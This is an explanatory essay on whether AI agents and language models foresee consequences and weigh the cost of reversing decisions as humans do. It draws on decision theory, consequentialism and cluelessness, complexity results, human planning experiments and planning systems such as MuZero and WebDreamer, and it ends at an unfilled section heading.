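# Whether machines can weigh consequences and the cost of changing a decision as humans do

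## What the question asks

Deliberation is reasoning that compares possible actions and ends in a choice or a plan. People who deliberate well predict what each action may lead to, weigh the possible outcomes, and consider the cost of changing the decision later. Philosophers have long studied deliberation, and psychologists measure how well people do it. Engineers now build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that book travel, manage files and run code with little supervision. Whether these systems weigh consequences and the cost of changing a decision as humans do depends partly on how they behave in experiments and partly on what "as humans do" means.

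A small example illustrates most of the question. A traveller tells an AI agent, a system that acts through tools such as an airline's booking software, to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, then searches the next departure and finds no seat. It accurately reports that the rebooking failed, but the traveller now has neither the old seat nor a new one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed leading models making this mistake in *AgentAbstain*, a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. A careful agent would have searched first, since searching changes nothing. If it found no seat, it could have told the traveller while the old booking still stood.

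### Three abilities

Making a good decision about the flight requires foresight, weighing, and an estimate of the reversal cost. Foresight here means predicting that the next departure may be full. Weighing means settling how much competing considerations count against each other in a particular case, such as how much a window seat is worth compared with having a flight at all. The reversal cost is everything lost in changing a decision once made, including what nobody can restore. For the traveller, that might be a higher fare, an hour on the phone, and the original seat, if the airline has sold it to someone else.

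Any one of these can fail while the other two work. For example, an agent might overlook the possibility of full flights, yet correctly rank being stranded as far worse than sitting in a middle seat and know exactly what it takes to recover a cancelled ticket. It will still cancel first because it predicts that nothing can go wrong.

Suppose the agent's forecast does include the full flight, and it has correct information that cancelled seats on this airline cannot be recovered. It will still cancel first if it gives more weight to following the instruction in the order stated than to getting the traveller to the destination. The error is then in how it ranks the outcomes, since its prediction was sound.

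An agent can also forecast well and rank the outcomes sensibly, yet misjudge how easily a decision can be reversed. Users can undo much of what software does, such as restoring a deleted paragraph with a keystroke. An agent that assumes a flight cancellation is as easy to undo could cancel a booking, find the next flight full, and fail to restore the old booking.

In each of these stories the agent cancels before it searches, so an observer who sees only those two steps cannot tell which ability was missing. Anyone trying to fix the agent needs to know, because better data on how often flights fill up would help with a bad forecast but not a bad ranking. The abilities also interact. If the airline reinstated cancelled bookings for free, poor foresight would do the traveller little harm.

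Engineers have their own reasons to separate the consequences of a decision from the cost of changing it. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding whether an agent should carry out a step directly or take some precaution first, multiplies the estimated chance of an error by the estimated severity of its consequences. It separately classifies each action as read-only, reversible, compensable (a later action can make up for it) or irreversible. The class determines which precautions are available, such as rehearsing the action in a copy of the environment or asking a human for approval. The separation is incomplete because the severity estimate also includes the cost of rolling an action back.

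### The machines in question

The worry behind the flight case is much older than software agents. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is complete. He wrote that people who use such a machine had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

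Wiener's point was partly about speed and partly about information. A person who has the power to stop a machine may still fail to do so because they don't learn in time that it needs stopping. The traveller could have halted the cancellation with one word, but first heard of trouble after it had happened. Wiener places the responsibility for foresight on the people who start the machine. Whether the machine can take on some of that responsibility depends on what kind of machine it is.

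The same article describes two game-playing programs. The simpler one scored each legal move using fixed numerical weights for factors such as pieces gained or lost and piece mobility, then played the highest-scoring move. Such a program maximises a score that people wrote. A flight-booking version might score each option on fare, seat and arrival time. If its programmers left the risk of stranding the traveller out of the score, the program would do nothing to avoid it, however long it ran.

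The other program paused from time to time to search the record of past games for the weighting that best fitted the games won as opposed to those lost. Wiener reported that such checkers programs could outplay the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours. This resembles what engineers now call reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that marks how well it did, and adjusts so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. A booking system that practised on simulated travellers, with a heavy penalty for every one it stranded, would probably come to search before cancelling, even though nobody had written that rule down. It would still be an open question whether anything inside the system amounted to a prediction that the traveller might be stranded, or only to a habit formed by the penalties.

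A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The further training may use chosen examples from a particular field. It may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or answers that can be verified as correct, as in mathematics. Developers have also trained many models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before giving an answer. Such a model, asked about the flight, may well advise looking for a seat before giving up the old one, but giving that advice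 does not change anyone's booking.

An agent built on a language model adds tools and the code that connects the model to them, which developers call scaffolding. The model reads the instruction and everything that has happened so far, then produces a request to use a tool. The scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a closing message. If an agent issues a request to cancel a flight and then a request to search for another, the flight is cancelled before the search begins, whereas a model that gives the same two steps in answer to a quiz question has only made an error that a reader can point out.

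These kinds of machine overlap considerably. Most language models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, and an agent can use an ordinary score-maximising program as a tool. So saying that a system "just maximises a score" or "just predicts text" may describe only one stage of its development or one of its parts.

### Expected value

Scores and rewards both raise the problem of comparing options whose results are uncertain. The standard tool is expected value: the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an option A with n possible outcomes,

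EV(A) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome if one chooses A, and each v is the value of that outcome. Take a walker who puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent. A dry walk with free hands is worth 10 to the walker, a walk with an umbrella is worth 6 in any weather, and a soaking is worth 0.

- Take the umbrella: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 6 = 6
- Leave it at home: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7

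By this calculation, the walker should leave the umbrella at home unless the chance of rain rises above 40 per cent.

Philosophers usually call the quantity expected utility, where utility is a number representing how good an outcome is for the decision-maker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the view that a decision-maker ought to maximise expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing suitable means to one's ends. Rival theories start from difficulties such as imprecise probabilities and goods that are hard to compare on a single scale.

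The probabilities in the formula come from foresight, and the values come from weighing the outcomes. The formula has no separate term for the cost of changing a decision, so that cost counts only if whoever sets up the calculation includes among the outcomes what happens when the decision-maker later tries to reverse the decision.

### "The way humans do"

Saying that a machine decides as humans do could mean that it makes the same choices in the same circumstances. It could also mean something that sounds stronger, that its choices come from the same kind of process or understanding.

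Two agents can act the same way for different reasons. For example, both may search for a seat before cancelling anything. One does so because an engineer added that instruction after a complaint. The other has worked out that the traveller could otherwise end up with no flight. They may act differently when the traveller asks to swap one hotel room for another, which the instruction does not cover. Two people may also go through the same considerations with equal care and choose differently because one of them minds an aisle seat less.

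René Descartes already relied on the distinction in 1637. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* reprints, he allowed that machines might do certain things as well as people or better. But he argued that they would fail at others, and that these failures would show that they "did not act from knowledge". He was using what a machine does to infer what lies behind it. In 1950 Alan Turing, the mathematician and computing pioneer, proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a test. A judge sends typed questions to a computer and a woman in sealed rooms and tries to work out which is which. If the judge does no better than chance, the computer passes, whatever went on inside it.

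Researchers who study moral judgement in language models make a similar distinction. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham who worked on the problem with researchers from Google DeepMind, separates moral performance from moral competence. The UAB Reporter (2026) explains that performance is producing acceptable moral answers, and competence is producing them because of the considerations that matter morally. Researchers can look for the difference by varying the details of a case. A surprise party can excuse a lie to one's spouse, but the lie is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. Similarly, the day of the week should not affect whether an agent cancels first, but a guarantee that the airline will restore the booking may affect it greatly.

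The wording of a test can also reveal part of the answer. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) criticizes moral tests whose scenarios already highlight the relevant features, since finding those features in a mass of detail is part of the task. For example, a tester who asks a model whether to check for seats before cancelling has already pointed out the problem the model was supposed to foresee.

"Humans" is also ambiguous. It may mean people as they actually decide, often in a hurry and with incomplete information, or people at their best, with time, information and practice. An agent that cancels first might do no worse than a distracted traveller but much worse than a good travel agent. One that checks every booking twice might choose as the travel agent would, and therefore differently from most travellers. A finding that a model "matches humans" is hard to interpret without knowing which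 people took the test and under what conditions.

In a widely used textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort definitions of AI roughly by whether the system is meant to think or to act, and by whether it is judged against human performance or ideal rationality. Even people at their best do not quite meet the standard of ideal rationality, which may require more than any person could deliver, such as a probability for every possible outcome of a cancelled flight.

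## Which consequences count as foreseeable, and whether they can be computed

A doctor sees a patient with a mild infection. If the doctor waits, the infection will clear up slowly, an outcome worth 5 to the patient. An antibiotic would clear it up in days, which is worth 10, but the drug gives some patients a dangerous reaction, worth −100. The doctor thinks that about one patient in a thousand reacts this way, and prescribes the drug. The patient's file, unread on the desk, records an earlier reaction that puts this patient's chance nearer 30 per cent. The patient takes the pills and recovers without a reaction.

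Whether the doctor chose well depends on which consequences count.

| Consequences counted | Prescribing | Waiting | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual | 10 | 5 | Prescribe |
| Expected, on the doctor's own beliefs | 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100 = 9.89 | 5 | Prescribe |
| Expected, on the evidence in the room | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23 | 5 | Wait |

Actual consequences are everything that follows from an act, including what nobody could have known. Expected consequences are the possible outcomes, each with its probability at the time of the decision. A foreseeable consequence is an outcome that a reasonable decision-maker with the available evidence could have anticipated, whether or not this doctor did. Here the reaction was foreseeable but never happened. If the patient's file had been clean and the patient had reacted anyway, the drug would have done terrible harm even though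 prescribing it was the better choice on the evidence.

An outcome can be very unlikely and still foreseeable. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) counts an effect as foreseeable if the decision-maker has clear overall reason to think it more likely on one option than on another. A drug reaction that affects one in a thousand patients qualifies, because a patient who never takes the drug cannot react to it.

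### Results, prospects and intentions

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories in which an act's rightness depends entirely on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. Objective consequentialism uses the actual consequences, so the doctor's prescription counts as right. Under subjective consequentialism, which uses the expected consequences, whether the prescription counts as right depends on whether the probabilities come from the doctor's beliefs or from the evidence. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) opens with the same distinction between objective and subjective rightness.

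Nobody can follow the objective theory directly, because the doctor has to choose before knowing the results. The theory also requires facts about what would have happened if the doctor had waited. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, calls the theory's foundations "highly dubious" and considers replacing actual consequences with short-term ones or with probabilities.

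The law of negligence uses the evidence-based standard. In 1951 the crew of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and damaged a wharf and two other ships. The wharf's owners lost their claim in 1961 because, on the evidence in their case, nobody could reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. The owners of the two ships won theirs five years later, because their evidence showed that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have recognised a small risk, and stopping the leak would have cost almost nothing. The engineer was judged by what a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen, so failing to think about the risk was no defence. By that standard, the agent that cancelled a flight before looking for another could foresee that the next one might be full, because it had a search tool it could have used.

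Many people also think it matters whether a person intends a harm or merely foresees it. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, describes a military drone on its way to destroy enemy aircraft at a base when civilians gather there, apparently as human shields. One commander might order the strike to destroy the aircraft, knowing that civilians will die. Another might order it to kill the civilians and frighten their government. If the civilians escaped in time, only the first commander's plan would still succeed. Under the traditional doctrine of double effect, only the first strike could be permissible, and only if the military gain is large enough to justify the deaths.

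The two strikes may have the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and so the same expected value. In that case, a program that only adds up outcomes cannot tell them apart. A program could distinguish them if its description of each plan also recorded which outcomes the plan relies on. In 2017, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord published a method for automating the doctrine. Some philosophers think the distinction has no moral weight, and that rules against harming people apply just as strongly to collateral damage.

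### How far the effects of an act reach

All of this assumes that the foreseeable consequences are a fair guide to the whole. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that they are not. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his argument in nine steps, which shorten to five:

1. Many acts affect which people are later born, and what those people do affects who is born after them.
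2. The foreseeable consequences of such an act are therefore a tiny part of its actual consequences.
3. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
4. So if consequentialism is true, almost nobody can tell whether such an act is right. This includes Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust.
5. People can tell that Hitler acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

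Small acts have equally far-reaching consequences. In an example from Greaves, someone walking home helps an old lady across the road. Both then arrive everywhere a little later that day and delay other people by a few seconds. One of those people conceives a child that evening, and the delay is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child does is partly a result of the help, and much of it will matter more than whether the old lady got across the road.

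Greaves argues that such effects don't fade with time, because the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows from one generation to the next. We also cannot assume that the good and bad effects will cancel out. If an act has n independent effects, each equally likely to raise or lower the value of the world by 1, the total will on average be about 0.8√n away from zero, which is 8 for a hundred effects and 80 for ten thousand. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will have better actual consequences than another.

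The main reply is to go back to judging acts by their expected value rather than their actual consequences. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. If the dictator has value v and probability p either way, this possibility changes the difference in expected value between the two options by pv − pv = 0. That leaves the foreseeable effects, which favour helping.

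This reply needs some form of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, as many philosophers do, because it can give contradictory probabilities. If a book's colour is unknown, the probability that it is red is one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when the options are ten different colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false and that nobody knows exactly how to restrict it. But she points out that medical statistics relies on some version of it, since researchers have to start from neutral probabilities before the trial data come in. Her reply succeeds for the old lady, because every story about helping her has an exact counterpart about walking past, so nobody would have a basis for being 90 per cent confident that helping her would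 be what led to the dictator.

It does not work for every decision. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives probably affects population size for decades, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. She explores the idea that a person in this position should hold several probability assignments at once, some of which favour donating and some of which do not. On a permissive rule, an option is acceptable unless another beats it on every assignment, so both donating and not donating are acceptable. On a strict rule, an option is acceptable only if no other beats it on any assignment, so neither is acceptable. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that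 her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

Greaves also notes that the problem isn't limited to consequentialists, since any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences. Machines face it too, because in the simple cases the evidence is missing for everyone, and a faster processor does not supply it. A machine with better data could foresee more effects, such as how bednets change birth rates, but it would still have to judge whether a larger population is good.

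Whether an agent has to consider the distant future probably depends more on the scope of its goal than on whether it is a human or a machine. An automated booking agent and a human travel agent can both ignore the 22nd century if their only task is to get a traveller home, but anyone trying to make the whole of history go as well as possible has to consider it. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a forum comment, asks whether even a machine that wanted only to maximise the world's paperclips would be clueless. If Greaves is right about complex cases, it might well be, because it would face similar questions about which present act leads to more paperclips in a thousand years.

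### The argument from the halting problem

A machine that knows the foreseeable consequences still has to reach a verdict from them, and Passamonti argues that nobody can guarantee it will. His argument is about machines that learn their moral principles from examples, which would include language models.

The argument uses a result that he traces to Turing's work of 1936. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm, or fixed step-by-step procedure, gives the right answer in every case. The halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever, is undecidable. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops for ever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "loops". Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

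Passamonti's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral reasoning can take the form of an algorithm, which determines whether an action has some moral property and whether it is consistent with the agent's earlier commitments.
2. An artificial agent is a computer, so the limits of computers apply to it.
3. By the halting result, no "Moral Checking Machine" can determine with certainty whether the agent will reach an answer or go on calculating for ever.
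4. A moral agent must be certain to reach a decision in all circumstances and in the time available.
5. So an artificial agent of this kind is not a moral agent.

In the drone case, the machine has already locked onto the base when the civilians appear. It should now decide whether to strike or abort. If its calculation never ends, the last instruction still stands, so the strike goes ahead without any decision to kill the civilians.

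The weak point is the step to premise 3. The halting result rules out a single checker that works for every possible program, but an engineer can still build a particular program that is certain to finish. The drone's designers could add a timer that aborts the strike if two seconds pass without an answer. A typical language model performs a limited amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces, and its developers can cap the length of the output. Passamonti stresses that principles learned from data are inscrutable. They often are, and this makes it hard to know what the machine will decide, but whether it will stop is a separate question.

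He could reply that an abort triggered by a timer isn't a moral decision. That would be reasonable about the timer, but his argument would then rest on a claim about what counts as deciding and would no longer depend on the halting problem.

Passamonti's contrast between machines and people depends on the premise that "a human operator would always decide on a new action", even if the decision is to carry on as before. He offers no evidence for this. An operator might freeze, or still be arguing with a superior officer when the drone arrives. The premise also fits badly with his assumption that people and machines use the same process of moral decision-making. If that process is an algorithm that a computer could run, the halting result covers people too. Passamonti does not show that human reasoning does something no algorithm can do, which he would need to do to exempt them.

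The drone case is a good practical warning about what a machine does by default while it is still calculating. If the default were to abort, the civilians would remain alive and the aircraft would be available for a later strike, even if the calculation were unfinished.

### Counting the plans

Some problems have an algorithm that always finishes but takes too long to be useful. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n², and intractable if the number grows faster, as 2ⁿ does.

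*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) starts with an agent that has perfect foresight. The agent can learn the exact value of any plan's result in a single step, so it only has to find the best plan. Scoring each action separately would be quick, but actions interact. Stenseke compares this to a salad bar, where a customer who takes everything that tastes good on its own ends up with ingredients that don't go together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple.

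Suppose the booking agent has four possible actions: search for a seat, cancel the old flight, book a new one, and ask the traveller. If it can use each action at most once, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations of actions. Order also matters, because the agent should search before it cancels. Counting each order separately gives 4 plans with one action, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with four, or 64 in all. If every action can succeed or fail, the 24 longest plans alone have 24 × 16 = 384 possible endings.

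A computer can check 384 endings in an instant. But ten actions allow 9,864,100 ordered plans, even without counting failures. Twenty actions allow about 6.6 billion billion, which would take a computer about 210 years to check at a billion per second.

Weighing consequences is even harder to compute without perfect foresight. Stenseke surveys results showing that exact reasoning with probabilities is intractable in general, and that even good approximations can be intractable. For an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and plans with no end date, finding the best course of action is undecidable. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

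Researchers disagree about whether some moral theories are easier to compute than others. *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) compared hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, the view that morality consists of duties and rules. It found hedonism the least complex and the other two equally complex. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) extended moral evaluation from single actions to whole plans and studied its complexity. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius, 2022) reports two results from a later paper by the same three researchers. The time needed to check a plan against certain deontological rules grows only in proportion to the plan's length, while checking it against utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.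 These results probably differ from Reynolds's because the papers turned the theories into computations in different ways. For example, a program can apply a rule against lying by checking each step of a plan once, but to apply a rule against doing anything that leads to a death, it must also predict what each step will cause.

Rules can also store the results of past calculations. Stenseke and Balkenius ran three simple programs through 300 decisions in a simulated world with ten recurring situations. The first program tried every action and compared the results each time a situation came up. The second took the first action with a good enough result, which was faster but led to worse outcomes. The third searched like the first but saved the best action as a rule for that situation. It did as well as the first program with a twentieth of the computation, because the same ten situations recurred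 with the same values. A saved rule is less reliable when circumstances change, for example when an airline stops giving refunds.

These results describe the worst case of a general problem, and many real decisions are small or have a structure that makes them easier. When a problem is intractable, people don't solve it exactly either, but use shortcuts that limit how far ahead they plan. The results therefore don't show that machines fail where people succeed. Stenseke hypothesizes that human morality is subject to the same kind of limits, but warns that applying this idea to people is speculative. If the hypothesis is right, both people and machines have to approximate, and the useful comparison is how good their approximations are. Reynolds adds that computers need not be ethical in the same way as humans.

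Machines have an advantage in speed, but it helps less than one might expect. A computer that is a thousand times faster can handle about ten more possible actions in the same time if their order makes no difference, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, but only about two more if order matters. Extra speed still helps with small problems. Cancelling the old reservation first is less excusable for a machine that can check all 64 booking plans beforehand than for a traveller in a hurry at the gate. The standard of reasonable foreseeability can take account of this difference because it depends on what the decision-maker could have worked out with the evidence and time available.

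## How people and machines predict what an action will do

Anyone who plans ahead has to ignore most possibilities because there are too many to examine. Psychologists study which ones people ignore by giving them small planning problems whose best solution the experimenter can calculate.

### How far ahead people plan

A planning problem branches like a tree, because each action leads to a new situation that offers further actions. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that treats human planning as a search through such a tree.

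In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to search trees of this kind. The volunteers pressed one of two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. Every move won or lost a fixed amount, and they tried to earn as much as possible in two to eight moves. A few moves led to a large loss, which was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the rest. The largest gain was 140 for every group. When the large loss was 140, there was always an equally good route that avoided it, so people could ignore the moves beyond it without earning less. When it was 70, the best route sometimes went through the loss to reach the gain of 140.

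People tended to stop evaluating a sequence of moves once they reached a large loss, a behavior the researchers call pruning. They pruned just as much when doing so reduced their earnings. In three-move problems, they could accept a smaller loss to reach the gain that followed, but they tended to miss the same opportunity when it came deeper in a five-move problem.

These people erred at least partly because they failed to foresee the gain, and not only because they gave the loss too much weight. Huys and colleagues compared mathematical models of the choices. The volunteers treated losses as about 1.4 times as important as equal gains, but the models still fitted better when they included a tendency to stop looking ahead. For example, a traveller who dismisses every plan that begins with a cancellation fee may never notice that one of them ends with a full refund.

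Practice helps people plan further ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game like noughts and crosses, where the first player to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board wins. They fitted a search program to each player's moves and estimated how far ahead the player was planning from the length of the program's preferred line of play. Over five sessions, the estimate for 30 players rose by about one move. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the rating scale that chess players use, and the researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Planning depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile app.

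The estimates of four to six moves are less certain than the increase. Players reported planning fewer moves, and the program often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing.

People who have never played a game look ahead much less than experts do. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, described unfamiliar board games to 238 people and asked who would probably win. A model that looked one move ahead and imagined about six quick games explained 81 per cent of the variation in their average answers. A model of an expert, which searched about five moves deep, explained 65 per cent. Where the researchers could calculate the correct answers, the novices' answers were still fairly close to them. People can also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*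 (2025), the depth of people's first plans matched the depth that each puzzle required, from one step to eight.

People can make some good choices without looking ahead. Psychologists distinguish model-based choice, which works through the results of each action, from model-free choice, which relies on how well an action turned out in the past. *Models of morality* (2013) applies the distinction to ethics. Pushing a door has usually gone well and pushing a person has usually gone badly, so someone can avoid pushing people without predicting anything. This fails when a usually harmless action has a harmful result. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, a classic experiment found that people mix the two methods, although researchers now disagree about how clearly the experiment separates them. The booking system that learned from penalties to search before cancelling might also be relying on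 habit, but because people do so too, that alone would not mean it decides differently from them.

### Predicting how it will feel

A traveller may correctly predict a night at the airport but misjudge how miserable it will be. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and other psychologists found that people tend to overestimate how strongly events will affect them and for how long, an error known as the impact bias. *Using emotion to guide decisions* gives break-ups, higher incomes and holidays as examples. When people imagine a holiday, they picture the sunset over the beach and leave out the sunburn and the wet, sandy clothes. They also underestimate how quickly they will get used to things.

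This can distort decisions about keeping one's options open. In 2002 Gilbert and Jane Ebert let photography students keep one of their own prints. Students who could still swap their print liked it less than those whose choice was final. Students who only predicted their feelings expected no difference.

Psychologists dispute the size of the impact bias. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* summarises an argument by Levine and colleagues that much of the bias comes from how questionnaires are worded. People predict their feelings about an event fairly well, but do worse when asked how they will feel in general.

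People's everyday forecasts of their feelings are also better than the older experiments suggest. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 people every evening how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100. Compared with what people reported during the day, their forecasts were about 3 points too high for good feelings and about 6 points too high for bad ones. They did worse over a week, overestimating their bad feelings by 16 points. But they could tell which days would be better or worse than usual. In a second study, 69 people made similarly small errors about the event they were least looking forward to that day.

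Often this is all a decision requires. To choose between two flights, a traveller only needs to know which would be more unpleasant. The exact level of unpleasantness matters when the traveller has to weigh it against something else, such as the extra price of a refundable ticket.

### Imagined futures and moral judgement

Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that imagining possible futures is central to morality. Suppose a shopper is tempted to steal something while the manager is looking away and the camera seems to be off. A thief considers the likely outcome of getting away with it. An honest shopper also imagines being seen by the manager, being recorded by the camera, or feeling guilty next week, and treats these unlikely outcomes as reason enough not to steal.

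Arvan thinks that conscience consists largely of such worries, which people learn from bad bets in childhood and adolescence. Since nobody knows which future will happen, he argues that it is rational to act in ways that all of one's possible future selves could endorse. Some of those selves will care about other people, so he derives principles of fairness, such as avoiding coercion and helping others.

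He supports the theory with two kinds of evidence. Groups who imagine the future poorly, such as psychopaths and young children, also tend to behave less responsibly. In experiments, prompting people to think about their future led them to save more and made them less inclined to lie or cheat, while magnetic stimulation that interfered with imagining the future had the opposite effect. The comparison of groups is weak evidence, because psychopaths and children differ from other people in many ways. The experiments are stronger evidence, but they show only that imagining the future contributes to moral behaviour, not that morality is based on it.

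Arvan then argues that AI could do this better than people. A moral agent has to interpret words such as "harm", and he thinks people settle their meaning by anticipating how others will react and adjusting when they object. A machine with more processing power could anticipate more of these reactions. The experiments on pruning suggest that there is room for improvement, since people sometimes stop looking ahead just before the part of the future that matters. But Arvan's shopper is honest out of fear of regret, and processing power doesn't give a machine that fear. Engineers could penalize a machine for outcomes that people would regret, which might produce similar choices without anything like worry.

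### How a machine looks ahead

The oldest method is to search the tree directly. The program starts from the current situation and lists the available actions. It uses rules to work out what each action leads to, repeats this for the new situations, and scores the ones where it stops. Then it passes the score of the best option at each decision back to the decision before it.

How far ahead a machine looks can change what it does. Suppose the traveller's present seat is worth 6, a window seat on the next flight is worth 10, and having no flight is worth 0. There is a 70 per cent chance that the next flight has a window seat, and the airline doesn't let anyone hold two bookings at once. The table gives the expected value of the best plan that starts with each action.

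| Moves considered | Leave the booking alone | Cancel first | Search first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Two | 6 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | 6 |
| Three | 6 | 7 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 |

A program that looks one move ahead finds no benefit in searching, because a search leaves the booking unchanged. If it looks two moves ahead, it can plan to cancel and rebook, so it cancels first. It must look three moves ahead to find the careful plan, which is to search, then cancel and rebook if there is a seat.

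Programs need shortcuts to search large trees. One is Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays out many possible futures and averages the results, dividing its effort between actions that look promising and actions it has hardly tried. Somebody still has to supply the rules that determine what each action does, which is easy for chess but hard for an airport.

MuZero, which the AI company DeepMind described in full in 2020, learned its own substitute for the rules. It is a historical example of a learned world model, and it consists of three functions that a neural network computes:

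- s₀ = h(o) turns an observation o, such as a picture of the board, into an internal state s₀.
- (r₁, s₁) = g(s₀, a₁) takes that state and a possible action a₁, and predicts the reward r₁ and the next state s₁.
- (p₁, v₁) = f(s₁) estimates which actions look promising in the new state (p₁) and how well things will eventually turn out from there (v₁).

MuZero applies g repeatedly to follow a sequence of actions without carrying any of them out. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search over these predicted states and then makes a real move. In training, it adjusted all three functions to bring its predictions closer to the rewards and results of actual play. It matched DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though only AlphaZero had the rules for its search. It also learned 57 Atari video games.

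A language model can do something similar in words, because it has read many descriptions of what happens after people do things. In 2024 Yu Gu and colleagues built a web agent called WebDreamer on this idea. At each step it does the following:

1. The language model proposes a few actions, such as clicking a particular button.
2. For each action, it writes a short description of what the website would show afterwards.
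3. It rates how much closer each imagined result is to the user's goal.
4. The agent carries out the action with the best rating and starts again from the real result.

An ordinary tree search on a website would have to click each button, check the result and go back, but it can't go back after clicking a button that buys a ticket. WebDreamer predicts the results of actions before taking them, and it did better than agents that acted without such predictions.

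### The frame problem

Cancelling a flight has many effects. It changes a number in a database, frees a seat, may start a refund and may cancel the return flight. It doesn't change the traveller's name or the weather. The frame problem is how to tell which effects of an action are relevant without checking them all.

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes noticed that a program reasoning in formal logic needs statements of what an action does not change, such as "cancelling a flight does not change the traveller's name". With 50 actions and 200 facts, a programmer might have to write almost 10,000 of them. Logicians later found compact ways to state that everything stays the same unless an action changes it.

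Philosophers took up a broader version of the problem. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still working through irrelevant ones, such as that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot tries to sort the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones, and it also runs out of time because there are thousands of irrelevant ones to identify.

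Learned models avoid the third robot's mistake because they don't go through a list. MuZero was trained only to predict rewards, good moves and results, so its internal state could leave out details that never affected the game. A language model benefits in a similar way from what people choose to write about. Advice about cancelling flights, for example, mentions refunds and return tickets much more often than the colour of the departure board.

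This is a good practical answer to the frame problem, but it isn't guaranteed to work. The model learns what is relevant from its training, so it may miss an effect that rarely mattered there but matters a great deal now. If an airline has an unusual rule that cancelling one passenger's seat also cancels a child's seat on another booking, a model may not check for it. People have the same weakness, as the forgotten sunburn shows, and psychologists have no complete account of how people pick out what matters either.

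### Whether language models foresee the results of their own actions

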